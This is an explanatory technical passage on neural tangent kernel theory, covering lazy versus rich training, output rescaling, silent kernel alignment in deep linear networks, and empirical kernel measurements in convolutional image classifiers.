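In Bordelon and colleagues' theory, each component's error on new inputs depends only on how much of that component the target contains, so the components again appear not to interact. They warn that this is an artefact of their approximation and might fail in a full treatment. The exact result above concerns eigenvectors of the kernel matrix on the training examples. A finite sample generally mixes the eigenfunctions of the full input distribution, so an error in one can affect what the network learns about another. The non-interaction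 test should therefore use components computed on the training data.

Learning depends on the labels as well as the kernel. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) compared two MNIST tasks, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. The kernel's eigenvalues were very similar on both sets of images, but the leading components accounted for more of the target in the first task, and its error fell faster as the dataset grew. So the same architecture can have nearly the same set of learning rates on two tasks while the push from training is spread very differently across the components, because the labels weight them differently.

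Spectral bias also appears in modern image classifiers, where *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) measured it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The paper also found that changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall, but lower frequencies near the examples of each class. The claim that networks prefer simple functions, and that simple functions generalise, is too crude to summarise this result. These classifiers need not be lazy, so seeing a network learn smooth patterns first is weak evidence that its kernel is fixed.

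### What early stopping keeps and leaves out

If we stop training at time t, a component with eigenvalue λ has lost a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of its initial error. In the house-price example, training until t = 3 removes 95 per cent of the shared error and 26 per cent of the difference. Components with eigenvalues well above 1/t have lost almost all their error, and those with eigenvalues well below 1/t have lost very little.

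Jacot and colleagues offer this as a reason why early stopping reduces overfitting, since the components with small eigenvalues are typically noisier. Rahaman and colleagues observed the effect when they added a high-frequency pattern to the targets for MNIST images and trained a network with squared error. They tracked its outputs along the eigenfunctions of a Gaussian kernel, which was fixed and did not come from the network. Around the 200th iteration, the network had fitted the true labels but little of the added pattern, and its error against the true labels was at its lowest. After that, the training loss kept falling while this error rose.

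Early stopping helps only when the noise is in the slow components. When Rahaman and colleagues added low-frequency noise, the network fitted it early and the best validation performance suffered. Early stopping can also miss real signal in the slow components. Two inputs may be similar under the kernel but need different outputs, like two similar houses with very different prices. A network stopped early will give them similar outputs, even though the loss penalises this throughout training. The network one actually gets can therefore be very different from the one that training would eventually produce under a fixed rule.

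The lazy approximation also becomes less reliable as training continues. To remove a residual rᵢ, the weights of the linearised model must move a distance |rᵢ|/√λᵢ, which is 1 for the shared error and about 3.2 for the difference. In a network of finite width, the kernel is more likely to change appreciably over the longer distance, so the predicted schedule should fail first for the slow components.

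### Cross-entropy couples the components

Under cross-entropy with two classes, the network outputs a logit f, the predicted probability of class 1 is p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and the label y is 0 or 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is p − y, so the function-space equation becomes

df/dt = −K (p − y)

The residual is now the predicted probability minus the label, so it depends on the network's confidence. For an example with label 1, the residual is −0.01 when p = 0.99, −0.5 when p = 0.5 and −0.99 when p = 0.01. Its size never exceeds 1, whereas the residual under squared error grows in proportion to the distance from the target.

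The components also affect each other. Suppose two similar images both have label 1 and the same kernel as the two houses. If their logits are 0 and 2, their residuals are −0.5 and −0.119, and the push on the difference component is 0.1 × 0.381/√2 ≈ 0.027. Adding 2 to both logits changes only the shared component, but the residuals become −0.119 and −0.018, and the push on the difference component drops to about 0.007. Under squared error, that push would not change.

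The coupling arises because the step from logits to probabilities acts on each example separately, while a component is usually a pattern across several examples. If every component involved just one example, as in networks A and B, there would be no coupling in the two-class case.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses a form of this coupling. It assumes a network in the kernel regime, with two classes and two interacting features. It defines the features by a singular value decomposition of the network's initial gradients multiplied by the labels. One feature starves another if making it stronger reduces the network's final response to the other. Intuitively, once the strong feature has made the network confident about an example, little residual is left for learning the weak one. A network can therefore neglect a useful feature because of an easier one, even if its kernel never changes.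 Such shortcuts can also arise in other ways. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) gives a linear example that doesn't meet the conditions for gradient starvation.

Despite the coupling, the current logits and the fixed K still determine the next change, because the probabilities depend only on the logits. We can still compute the whole course of training at initialisation, but we have to solve the equation numerically because the components no longer each follow their own exponential. A classifier can therefore fail the non-interaction test even if its kernel is constant. A better test for cross-entropy is to solve the equation with the initial kernel and compare the predicted logits with the real network's.

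This depends on the linearised model staying accurate. With labels of exactly 0 and 1, no finite logit gives zero loss. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that at any finite width, the empirical kernel eventually moves away from the infinite-width kernel if training never stops. They conclude that the theory does not apply to classification in this setting. That seems right for unlimited training, but not for the fixed training times that Jacot and colleagues' theorem covers.

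Some training setups also keep the kernel nearly constant indefinitely. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, proved that a wide network stays close to its linearised model throughout training if the loss penalises the weights' distance from their initial values. The gap shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. The penalty adds a term −β(f − f₀) to the function-space equation, where β is the strength of the penalty and f₀ is the initial function. The rule is therefore still fixed within a run, but it differs between seeds that start from different functions.

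They showed that the result also holds without the penalty if the targets give every class some probability, as in label smoothing, a common technique that replaces a label of 1 with something like 0.9. With the usual softmax, the result applies to the logits after subtracting their average, which does not affect the probabilities. With two classes and a target of 0.9, the logit settles at ln 9 ≈ 2.2 instead of growing for ever.

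## A small network made lazy by rescaling its output

A network does not have to be wide to be lazy. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed how to linearise the training of almost any model whose output varies smoothly with its parameters. One subtracts the model's initial output, so that it starts from zero on every input, and multiplies the difference by a large factor α:

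F(x) = α (f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀))

If α is 1,000, f has to change by only 0.001 for F to change by 1. The parameters can make that change by moving a very short distance, over which the gradients ∇f, and therefore the kernel, stay almost the same.

### Two parameters are enough

Our example is the model f(x) = α(uv − 1)x, with u = v = 1 at the start. Its slope, s = α(uv − 1), starts at 0. We train it on the single input x = 1 with target 1, so the slope has to rise to 1.

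The derivatives of the output with respect to u and v are αvx and αux, so the kernel is α²(u² + v²)xx′. The α² would make training α² times faster, and we cancel it by dividing the learning rate by α². (Chizat and colleagues divide the loss by α², which has the same effect.) The slope then follows

ds/dt = (u² + v²)(1 − s)

The kernel factor u² + v² starts at 2. Because u and v start equal and receive equal updates, they stay equal, so the factor is always 2uv. Training ends when uv = 1 + 1/α, so the factor ends at 2 + 2/α.

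| α | Final value of u and v | Final kernel factor | Rise in kernel factor | Time to remove 90% of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.414 | 4 | 100% | 0.74 |
| 10 | 1.049 | 2.2 | 10% | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1.005 | 2.02 | 1% | 1.14 |
| Linearised model | – | 2 | 0 | 1.15 |

At α = 1, the network removes 90 per cent of its error in 36 per cent less time than the linearised model predicts. The discrepancy is 6 per cent at α = 10 and 0.6 per cent at α = 100. The kernel always changes a little, however large α is, and no particular value of α separates lazy from non-lazy training. Fixed pressure is therefore a matter of degree, and one can say how fixed it is. At α = 100, a given residual produces a push that is at most 1 per cent stronger at the end of training than at the start, while at α = 1 the push can be twice as strong. (There is only one function component here, so it always receives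 the whole push.)

The change in the kernel factor also depends on the target. If the target slope is 10 instead of 1, the factor rises by a fraction 10/α instead of 1/α, as if α were ten times smaller. If the target is −1 and α = 1, u and v have to fall to zero, which takes the kernel factor from 2 to 0. The error then shrinks only as 1/(1 + 2t), and removing 90 per cent of it takes 4.5 units of time. At α = 100, the same target lowers the kernel factor only to 1.98. So predicting how lazy a network will be also requires knowing how far its outputs have to move.

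Subtracting the initial output is essential for the same reason. Without the −1, the slope would start at α, and uv would have to fall from 1 to 1/α to reach the target. At α = 100, the kernel factor would drop from 2 to 0.02, so a large α would make the network much less lazy. Pairing each hidden unit with another that has the same incoming weights and the opposite outgoing weight also works, because their initial outputs cancel.

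Infinite width gives different initialisations the same kernel, but a large α does not. If the model starts with u = 2 and v = ½, it computes the same initial function, but its kernel factor is 4.25 instead of 2. At α = 100, the factor rises to 4.26 during training.

### A criterion for laziness

To find out when a model will be lazy, Chizat and colleagues compared two effects of a small gradient step, the relative fall in the loss and the relative change in the output's gradients. Training is lazy if the loss falls a long way while the gradients hardly change. For squared error, this happens whenever the following number is far below 1:

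κ = ‖F₀ − y‖ · ‖∇²F‖ / ‖∇F‖²

Here F₀ is the list of initial outputs, y is the list of targets, and ∇F and ∇²F are the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, taken at the start. κ is the distance to the target times the curvature, divided by the square of the gradient. In the two-parameter model, the distance is 1, the curvature is α and the squared gradient is 2α², so κ = 1/(2α). The relative rise in the kernel factor, 1/α, is twice κ.

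Multiplying the output by ten makes the squared gradient a hundred times larger but the curvature only ten times larger, so κ falls. In very wide networks, the curvature does not grow this way. Chizat and colleagues argue that laziness comes from the scale of the model, not from having many parameters, and that people often choose this scale without realising it. For instance, doubling every initial weight in a two-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies the output by four. As long as the initial output is still zero, this has the same effect as multiplying α by four.

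A small κ is sufficient for laziness but not necessary. κ is based on the worst-case direction of parameter movement, so it can overstate how much the kernel will change. Suppose the two-parameter model has α = 1 but starts with u = 10 and v = 0.1. Then κ is about 0.01, yet the kernel factor rises by only 0.06 per cent, from 100.01 to 100.07. Kunin (2025) explains this with a conserved quantity in *An Introduction to the Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*. Under gradient descent with very small steps, u² − v² stays constant, and the kernel factor equals √((u² − v²)² + 4(uv)²). When u² − v² is large, changing uv has little effect on the kernel factor. Imbalance between the layers can therefore make a network lazy too, although with several inputs it matters which layer is larger. If the incoming weights are much larger than the outgoing one, Kunin finds that training can begin lazily and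 become rich later.

Chizat and colleagues also proved that, over any fixed training time, the gap between the real outputs and those of the linearised model is at most of order 1/α. For squared error, their explicit bound grows with the square of the number of steps, so the guarantee for a given α weakens as training continues. If the model can fit any targets on the training data, and the loss curves upwards at least as strongly as some quadratic, the gap stays at most of order 1/α however long training lasts. Squared error meets the condition on the loss, but cross-entropy does not, because it flattens out as the logits grow.

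### What making a network lazy costs

In their best-known experiment, Chizat and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network with three hidden units. They varied the size of the student's initial weights, which for this network is equivalent to varying the output multiplier α. Weights that started small changed a lot during training, while weights that started large barely changed, and the training loss fell to nearly zero in both cases. With 100-dimensional inputs, 1,000 training examples and 50 hidden units, the error on new inputs rose with the initial scale and then levelled off at exactly the linearised model's error. In 2026, Simon and colleagues reproduced the version with two-dimensional inputs, using 200 hidden units and varying α directly. The weights grew substantially at α = 0.1 and barely changed at α = 30, and the loss fell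 in both cases.

Lazy training can also get stuck when a network has too few parameters to fit all the data. Chizat and colleagues trained student networks on a continual supply of new examples and found that networks with large initial weights settled at a higher loss than networks with small ones. Parameter settings with lower loss existed, but they were too far from the initial weights for the linearised model to describe.

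Chizat and colleagues trained VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. As they raised α from 1 to 10 million by factors of ten, test accuracy fell considerably before levelling off. They compared how often each ReLU unit was on or off for the same test images before and after training, because a ReLU network whose units never switch is close to linear in its parameters. They did not track the kernel itself.

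They then widened the networks to give lazy training a better chance, and compared α = 1 with α = 10 million. The lazy version of VGG-11 reached 61.7 per cent test accuracy and the ordinary version 89.7 per cent. For a residual network, the figures were 56.7 and 91.0 per cent.

Keeping the kernel fixed explains only part of these gaps. The lazy networks also fitted their training images poorly, with accuracies of 61.0 and 55.0 per cent, against more than 99 per cent for the ordinary networks. Chizat and colleagues traced this to the kernel's eigenvalues. In VGG-11, the largest 0.2 per cent were about ten times the rest, so the network learned most components of the function slowly, and training ended before it had fitted them. Images of random pixels gave a similar pattern, which suggests that the architecture was responsible. Other methods with fixed features did much better on CIFAR-10,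 including two at 82.3 and 84.2 per cent, and a linearised convolutional network with a specially designed architecture reached 77.4 per cent. Much of the loss in accuracy therefore came from using a bad kernel, and a better fixed kernel would have reduced it.

### A map over width and output scale

In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020) measured the kernel directly while varying the width n and the output scale α. They used the centred output defined above and a network with the usual 1/√n factor in its last layer. In the main experiments, they trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers on 10,000 clothing images, divided into two classes, and varied α over eleven orders of magnitude.

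The relative change in the kernel over training depended on n and α almost entirely through the product √n·α, so a network with four times the width and half the output scale is equally lazy. Around √n·α = 1, the kernel changes by about its own initial size. Well above this, the relative change falls as 1/(√n·α), so increasing the product tenfold makes the change ten times smaller. Well below it, the relative change scales more steeply, as roughly 1/(√n·α)^1.3, so decreasing the product tenfold makes the change about twenty times larger. The transition between the two regimes is smooth.

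In the reproduction by Simon and colleagues, the output is multiplied by 1/n instead of 1/√n. Their α therefore equals √n times the α used here, and their values of 0.1 and 30 fall on either side of the boundary. Values of α from different papers can be compared only after checking what else multiplies the output.

The exponents are not universal either, since Lee and colleagues measured a rate nearer 1/n. With ReLU units instead of smooth ones, Geiger and colleagues found an intermediate range in which the change falls only as 1/√α. They also give a rough argument that, for small √n·α, the exponent is 2/(1 + 1/L) in a network with L hidden layers. This is 1 for a single hidden layer, as in the two-parameter model, and approaches 2 as L grows.

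Geiger and colleagues also explain the boundary in terms of time. The weights and hidden activations take a time of about √n·α to change appreciably, whereas a lazy network fits its data in a time of order 1, regardless of n and α. If √n·α is 100, training finishes long before the kernel would have changed. If it is 0.01, the kernel starts to change when the network has fitted almost none of the data. Even a network deep in the feature-learning regime is therefore close to its linearised model briefly at the start, so a fixed kernel early in training is weak evidence that it will stay fixed for the rest of the run.

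Geiger and colleagues' accuracy results are more favorable to lazy training than those of Chizat and colleagues. Fully connected networks usually did better when lazy, on clothing, digits, letters and CIFAR-10. A convolutional network did better with feature learning on CIFAR-10, and on the clothing images it did best in a narrow range of intermediate α. Feature learning was also better for a fully connected network when each digit image was compressed to ten numbers. These comparisons used only 10,000 training images and two classes, and the ranking may change with more data. Geiger and colleagues cite a later experiment with a convolutional network on digits, in which the error fell as the inverse cube root of the number of examples under lazy training and as the inverse square root under feature learning. At those rates, 64 times as much data would make the error four times smaller under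 lazy training and eight times smaller under feature learning.

### Measuring how lazy a network is

Researchers still treat the output scale as a way to move a network between the lazy and rich regimes. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out the whole transition for a family of simple linear networks as the initial weights shrink. For infinitely wide networks, *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (2024) describes a "richness scale" that runs from the standard scaling to the maximal update parametrisation (muP), under which every layer keeps learning features. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) says that the regime of such a network depends on initialisation scale, learning rate and width together. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, find long plateaus in the loss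 separated by sudden drops far towards the rich end, where the weights start near zero.

People often rescale the initial weights instead of the output, which makes experiments harder to interpret. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (2026) multiplies all the initial parameters by a common factor, but warns that this may also affect optimisation and conditioning (the spread between fast and slow directions of learning). A difference between two networks scaled by different factors might then come from how fast they train rather than how much their kernels change.

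How sharp the transition looks depends on what one measures. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) uses a parameter in muP to move the network continuously from lazy to rich. The hidden representations barely changed until the parameter reached a transition region, and changed much more beyond it. This is consistent with the smooth power laws, because changes of 0.1 and 1 per cent would both look like zero on such a plot. The paper's measure also compares the pattern of similarities between inputs and ignores the overall size of those similarities. It would show no change at any α in the two-parameter model, where only the size changes, even when the tangent kernel doubles.

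Learning times can also show whether a network is lazy. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) varied a richness parameter and compared how long networks took to learn components with different kernel eigenvalues. In the lazy regime, a component with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller takes 100 times as long to learn, as expected for a fixed kernel. In the rich regime, the time grows only as the square root of the eigenvalue ratio, so the same component takes about 10 times as long. At still higher richness, the exponent was about 0.4 instead of 0.5, which means roughly 6 times as long, though according to the paper this last figure probably depends on other training settings.

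## Deep linear networks, where the kernel turns towards the task

A deep linear network is a neural network without the nonlinear functions, so its layers are weight matrices multiplied together, as in f(x) = W₂W₁x. It can only compute linear functions of its input, however many layers it has. But the gradient for each matrix contains the other matrices, so the kernel changes as the weights grow. For some starting weights, we can still solve the training equations exactly.

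### Progress on a component speeds up its learning

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives how deep linear networks learn under squared error when the inputs are whitened, meaning that the input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The task then splits into components. Each component links an input pattern to an output pattern with a strength s, which measures how strongly the two are correlated in the data. The network starts with a small strength w for each component and has learned the component when w reaches s.

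They also assumed starting weights that give each component its own direction in the hidden layer. In that case w = ab, where a connects the input pattern to the hidden layer and b connects the hidden layer to the output pattern. Each component is then a copy of the two-parameter product model from the previous section, started near zero. If the weights are balanced, with a = b, the component follows

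dw/dt = 2w (s − w)

Here s − w is the residual, and 2w = a² + b² is the kernel's eigenvalue for the component. As the network learns a component, that component's eigenvalue grows, so the network learns it faster.

Suppose one component has strength s = 1, another has s = 0.5, and both start at w = w₀ = 0.01. The time to learn half of a component is ln(s/w₀ − 1)/(2s), which is 2.3 for the stronger component and 3.9 for the weaker one. If the kernel stayed at its initial value of 0.02, both would take about 34.

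| Time | w, stronger component | w, weaker component | Push on stronger | Push on weaker | Weaker component's share of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.026 | 0.129 | 0.025 | 16% |
| 2.3 | 0.501 | 0.085 | 0.500 | 0.070 | 12% |
| 3.9 | 0.961 | 0.251 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 63% |
| 6 | 0.999 | 0.446 | 0.001 | 0.048 | 98% |

With the frozen kernel, the weaker component's share would stay at 33 per cent, because both residuals would shrink at the same proportional rate. The order of learning in the table therefore comes entirely from the changing kernel. Before fading, the pushes also rise by a factor of 25 for the stronger component and 13 for the weaker one. Under squared error with a fixed kernel, the push on an eigenvector can only fall, so a rising push is a sign that the kernel has changed.

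These two components do not interact, so the network would pass that test for a fixed rule. It fails the other test, that each residual shrinks at a constant proportional rate, because the rate rises from 0.02 to 2 for the stronger component and from 0.02 to 1 for the weaker.

The equation for dw/dt holds only for balanced weights, so it is not a fixed function-space rule, even though it contains only w. The network initially learns a component with a = 1 and b = 0.01 50 times as fast as a balanced component with the same w of 0.01.

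Whether self-reinforcement makes learning faster or slower depends on what the network is compared with. A network with its kernel frozen at the *final* value of 2 would learn half of the stronger component by t = 0.34, well before the real network does.

### Smaller weights, more layers and random starts

Smaller initial weights delay learning and spread the components further apart in time. If w starts at 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the half-learning times become 4.6 and 8.5, and the gap between them grows from 1.6 to 3.9. The kernel's growth also matters more, since learning with a frozen kernel would now take about 3,500 time units.

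The equation for w is the logistic equation, which ecologists use for a population that grows in proportion to its size until resources run short. Ziyin and colleagues extend it to components that overlap in the data and obtain the Lotka–Volterra equation for competing species. They derive it from an approximation that applies to perceptrons, attention layers and convolutional networks, provided the weights are small. In their experiments, the approximation closely matched the real networks when the initial weights had a scale of 0.01, but differed visibly from them at 0.2.

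Depth makes the acceleration sharper. With L weight matrices, balanced weights follow

dw/dt = L w^(2 − 2/L) (s − w)

With three matrices, the component of strength 1 is half learned at t = 3.8 if w starts at 0.01, and at t = 20.7 if it starts at 0.0001. In the two-matrix network, the same change only moves the time from 2.3 to 4.6. According to Simon and colleagues, noisier mini-batches and a penalty on the size of the weights also strengthen the tendency to learn some components before others.

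Real networks start from random weights, so the components overlap in the hidden layer instead of each having a separate direction. They compete, which delays learning. Saxe and colleagues simulated this on a task with 32 input patterns and found that their formula still described linear networks reasonably well. They also found that networks with tanh units followed similar curves, but warn that this probably depends on the task.

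### The kernel turns before the loss falls

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, worked out what happens to the kernel when a linear network starts from small random weights. Their simplest network has one output, f(x) = a·Wx, where W holds the hidden units' incoming weights and a their outgoing weights. The target is y = s β·x, where β is a direction in input space. The kernel is

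K(x, x′) = xᵀ (WᵀW + ‖a‖² I) x′

Suppose the kernel initially has the same eigenvalue for every input direction. Because the output is close to zero, the targets almost entirely determine the residuals. With whitened inputs, the gradient then moves every unit's incoming weights only along β. This movement grows exponentially and soon becomes much larger than the random starting weights. The kernel becomes proportional to xᵀ(ββᵀ + I)x′, so its eigenvalue for β is twice that for any other direction.

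The kernel takes a time of order 1/s to turn towards the task, however small the initial weights are. The loss only starts to fall appreciably after a time of order (1/s) ln(s/σ²), where σ is the scale of the initial weights. If σ is small enough, the kernel finishes turning before the loss has fallen much, which Atanasov and colleagues call silent alignment.

Suppose s = 1, the kernel starts at 0.0002 in every direction, and the initial output is zero. Their equations then show that by t = 2 the kernel has grown to 0.0055 along β and 0.0028 along the other directions, a ratio of 1.93, while the loss has fallen by only 0.5 per cent. The network has learned half the target at about t = 5. By the end, the kernel is 2 along β and 1 elsewhere, so after t = 2 it grows by a factor of about 360, while the ratio rises only from 1.93 to 2.

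The loss curve therefore doesn't show that the rule has changed. If we replaced the target at t = 0 with an equally strong one perpendicular to β, the push would be the same as before. If we did so at t = 2, the push would be about half what it would be for an equal error along β, even though the network's outputs are still close to zero.

### A learned kernel with a different clock

Once the kernel grows only in overall size, we can write it as g(t)K∞, where K∞ is the final kernel and g(t) is a number that rises to 1. The outputs on the training data then follow

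df/dt = −g(t) K∞ (f − y)

If we measure time on a clock that runs at speed g(t), this becomes the equation for a fixed kernel. The outputs follow the same path as under K∞, but at a changing speed. They barely change during the alignment phase because the kernel is still so small. Atanasov and colleagues proved that, as the initial weights shrink, the final function approaches kernel regression with K∞.

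A network can therefore end up equivalent to kernel regression even if its rule was not fixed throughout training. A match between a trained network and regression with its own final kernel is only weak evidence that the network was lazy, and a better test would use the initial kernel. The result also shows how pressure can become nearly fixed after an early change. Once the kernel has aligned, the push from a given residual is always split between components in the same proportions, although the total push keeps growing with the kernel.

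However, the linear network is a poor test of whether the learned kernel matters for the final function. Atanasov and colleagues point out that, for whitened inputs, regression gives the same answer with any kernel along the training path, including the initial one. Their evidence on this point therefore has to come from nonlinear networks.

They measured kernel alignment with the score

A = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²)

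where y is the list of targets and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the kernel matrix's squared entries. The score ignores the kernel's overall size, and equals 1 if K is proportional to yyᵀ, so that the kernel responds only to errors shaped like the targets. A two-layer linear network does not get close to 1. With 30 whitened input directions, its score rises from about 0.18 to 0.35. In a linear network with L weight matrices, the final eigenvalue for β is L times the others, so ten matrices would give a score of about 0.88.

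They then trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten 0s and 1s. The score settled at around t = 50, before the loss and the kernel's size began to change at around t = 300. Regression with the final kernel matched the network's outputs on test images well, unlike regression with the initial kernel. A wide residual network trained with Adam on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images gave similar results, though for that experiment they computed the ordinary tangent kernel, which is not quite the one that governs training under Adam.

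### When the alignment is not silent

Large initial weights remove the delay, so the loss can fall before the kernel has finished turning. Unwhitened inputs are a separate problem because they make the incoming weights grow along Σβ early in training, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. This favours directions in which the inputs vary a lot.

For example, suppose the inputs have two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 1, and the target depends on them equally. β lies at 45 degrees to the axis of the first feature, but Σβ lies at only 14 degrees. The kernel first turns to 14 degrees and later turns another 31 degrees while the loss is falling, so during that later turn the rule changes in more than overall speed.

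In a linear network, the final function is still kernel regression with the final kernel, but this can fail in nonlinear networks. Atanasov and colleagues tested this with ReLU networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying how strongly they whitened the images. With less whitening, alignment continued while the loss fell, and regression with the final kernel matched the network less closely, though still much better than regression with the initial kernel.

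With several outputs, the weakest component has to align before the network learns the strongest one. For two-layer networks, this requires 1/s_min to be much smaller than (1/s_max) ln(s_max/w₀), where s_min and s_max are the smallest and largest strengths. If the strengths range from 0.1 to 1, w₀ has to be about 0.00005 just to make the two times equal. Even when the condition holds, components of different strengths grow at different times. In the earlier example with strengths of 1 and 0.5, the two eigenvalues start equal and end in a ratio of 2 to 1, and most of that change happens while the loss is falling. So the result that the kernel only grows in overall size really applies to a single target direction.

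Deeper networks also lack a clean separation between alignment and learning. With three or more weight matrices, the time to align and the time to learn both scale as σ^(2 − L), so smaller initial weights delay both by the same factor. Alignment still came first in the single-output experiments. In deeper networks trained on all ten digits, the loss began to fall before alignment was clearly complete.

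### How alignment speeds up training

Kernel growth speeds up learning. Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, asked whether the change in direction helps as well. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 ReLU units to tell odd digits from even ones. Training was much slower with the kernel frozen at initialization. It was still slower when they raised the learning rate to match the size of the network's final kernel, so the kernel's growth alone did not explain the difference.

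To see what kind of kernel change would help most, they studied a model in which the features behind the kernel change so as to make the next training step reduce the loss further. A number γ sets how fast the features can change, and γ = 0 gives a fixed kernel. If r is the list of residuals and r₀ its initial value, the kernel follows

K(t) = K₀ + γ (r₀r₀ᵀ − r rᵀ)

As the residuals vanish, the kernel gains a term γr₀r₀ᵀ, which is γyyᵀ if the network's initial output is zero. Requiring faster training therefore aligns the kernel with the targets. For a single component with a residual of 1 and an initial kernel of 0.02, setting γ = 2 halves the error in a time of 1.4 instead of 35.

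Gradient descent does not explicitly adjust features to make its next step more effective, so the model cannot by itself explain why real networks align. But the paper's analysis of deep linear networks gives a final kernel of the same form, proportional to K₀ + Hyyᵀ, where H is the number of hidden layers. Consistent with this, deeper ReLU networks reached higher alignment on MNIST. The paper also includes an experiment that varied the output scale of a wide residual network trained on 100 CIFAR-10 images. The loss fell at similar speeds at first, but once the kernels began to align, it fell faster in the networks with more feature learning. The model reproduced these curves qualitatively, with γ fitted to the alignment at the start and end of one run.

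Faster training does not necessarily mean better predictions on new inputs. Shan and Bordelon derived alignment in a two-layer ReLU network trained on random binary labels, which contain nothing that could generalise, and simulations confirmed it. The part of the kernel that comes from the output weights grew much faster along the labels than along a typical pattern. Their theory describes the kernel only on the training examples, and they leave its effect on test error to later work.

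When a network has several outputs, each one can also develop a different kernel during training. At infinite width under the standard scaling, all outputs share the same fixed kernel, so training corrects a given pattern of errors at the same rate in every output. In a ReLU network trained on ten classes of digits, Shan and Bordelon found that each output's kernel aligned more strongly with its own class than with the others, which they call kernel specialisation. For a simplified version of the task, they predicted that the part of the kernel responsible for this effect would grow about twice as fast along the output's own target as along the other targets, and their simulations agreed. Linear networks cannot specialise this way, at least when the targets are symmetric across outputs.

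## Image classifiers whose kernel was measured during training

To test whether an ordinary network's kernel changes during training, researchers compute the empirical NTK, which is the kernel of the finite network, at several points and compare the results. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups did this for convolutional image classifiers. The kernel usually changed a great deal, but the groups disagreed about whether it then stabilized.

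### How fast the kernel changed

The best-known measurements come from Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*. Their main network was ResNet-20, a small residual network, which they trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum for 160 or 200 epochs (passes through the training data), starting at a learning rate of 0.1 and cutting it two or three times. They found similar results for a wider residual network, a six-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-20 without batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales activations within each batch.

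To compare the kernel at two moments, they used the kernel distance

S(K, K′) = 1 − ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖)

where ⟨K, K′⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The distance ignores overall size, so it stays at 0 for network A from the first section, even though that network's kernel triples. Fort and colleagues also computed a kernel velocity, which is the distance between kernels 0.4 epochs apart, divided by 0.4. They measured the kernel on the logits, so the softmax could not cause the changes they saw.

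The velocity was high at first, dropped within two or three epochs, and then settled at a low value above zero. The cuts in the learning rate could have caused some of the slowing, so Fort and colleagues repeated the experiment at a constant rate and saw the same pattern.

The fast early period of training also affected which kernel a network ended up with. Researchers copied a partly trained network and continued training each copy with the batches in a different order. Copies made in the first epochs ended with less similar kernels than copies made later. The loss was also high between the weights of the early copies, along the straight line connecting them, but this barrier had almost vanished for copies made after two or three epochs. So networks with the same loss function, data and initial weights can finish with different function-space rules because of batch order alone.

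### Freezing the kernel partway through

Fort and colleagues then tested how useful the kernel was at each stage of training. They trained a network normally up to some epoch, replaced it with its linearisation around the current weights, and trained that linearised model for up to 200 more epochs. A model linearised after three or four epochs made at most a third as many errors as one linearised at the initial weights. A model linearised after 30 to 90 epochs roughly matched a network trained normally for 200 epochs.

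That last result is weaker than it sounds. The linearised model starts with the outputs the network has already learned, and so with the same accuracy. Fort and colleagues then trained it further and scored it when its test error was lowest. They also used a learning rate of 0.001, a hundred times smaller than before, and cutting the learning rate helps ordinary networks too.

In a control experiment for the learning rate, an ordinary network switched to a rate of 0.001 at the same epoch and trained until it converged. It clearly beat the linearised model only if the switch came in the first few epochs. After that, a frozen kernel did about as well as a moving one. This is good evidence that the rule is nearly fixed late in training when the steps are small, but much weaker evidence about training that continues at the original rate.

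Equal accuracy also does not mean that the linearised model and the real network compute the same function. For the wider residual network, putting the linearised model's learned weights back into the real network did not improve the real network's accuracy at all.

### A kernel that slows down has not stopped

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined the slow period more closely in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*. They read the earlier work as claiming that the late kernel is approximately fixed, although Fort and colleagues had reported a constant velocity above zero. Zhou and colleagues found that the kernel changed quickly for about 2,000 steps. After that, its distance from any chosen reference point rose for a while and then levelled off. The kernel was still moving, but within a narrow range of directions, which they call a cone.

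Zhou and colleagues found that late in training, the distance between two kernels had the same upper limit whether they were a short or a long time apart. If the distance no longer grows with the interval, doubling the interval halves the measured velocity. A constant velocity measured at one interval could therefore come from a kernel that moves back and forth with no net change.

The remaining movement was still useful. Among runs that all stopped at 10,000 steps, those that switched to linearised training later generally had better test accuracy, especially when the switch came after step 2,000. This is compatible with the older result, in which linearised models needed 30 to 90 epochs of normal training to catch up. At the common batch size of 128 images, 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10 are about 26 epochs.

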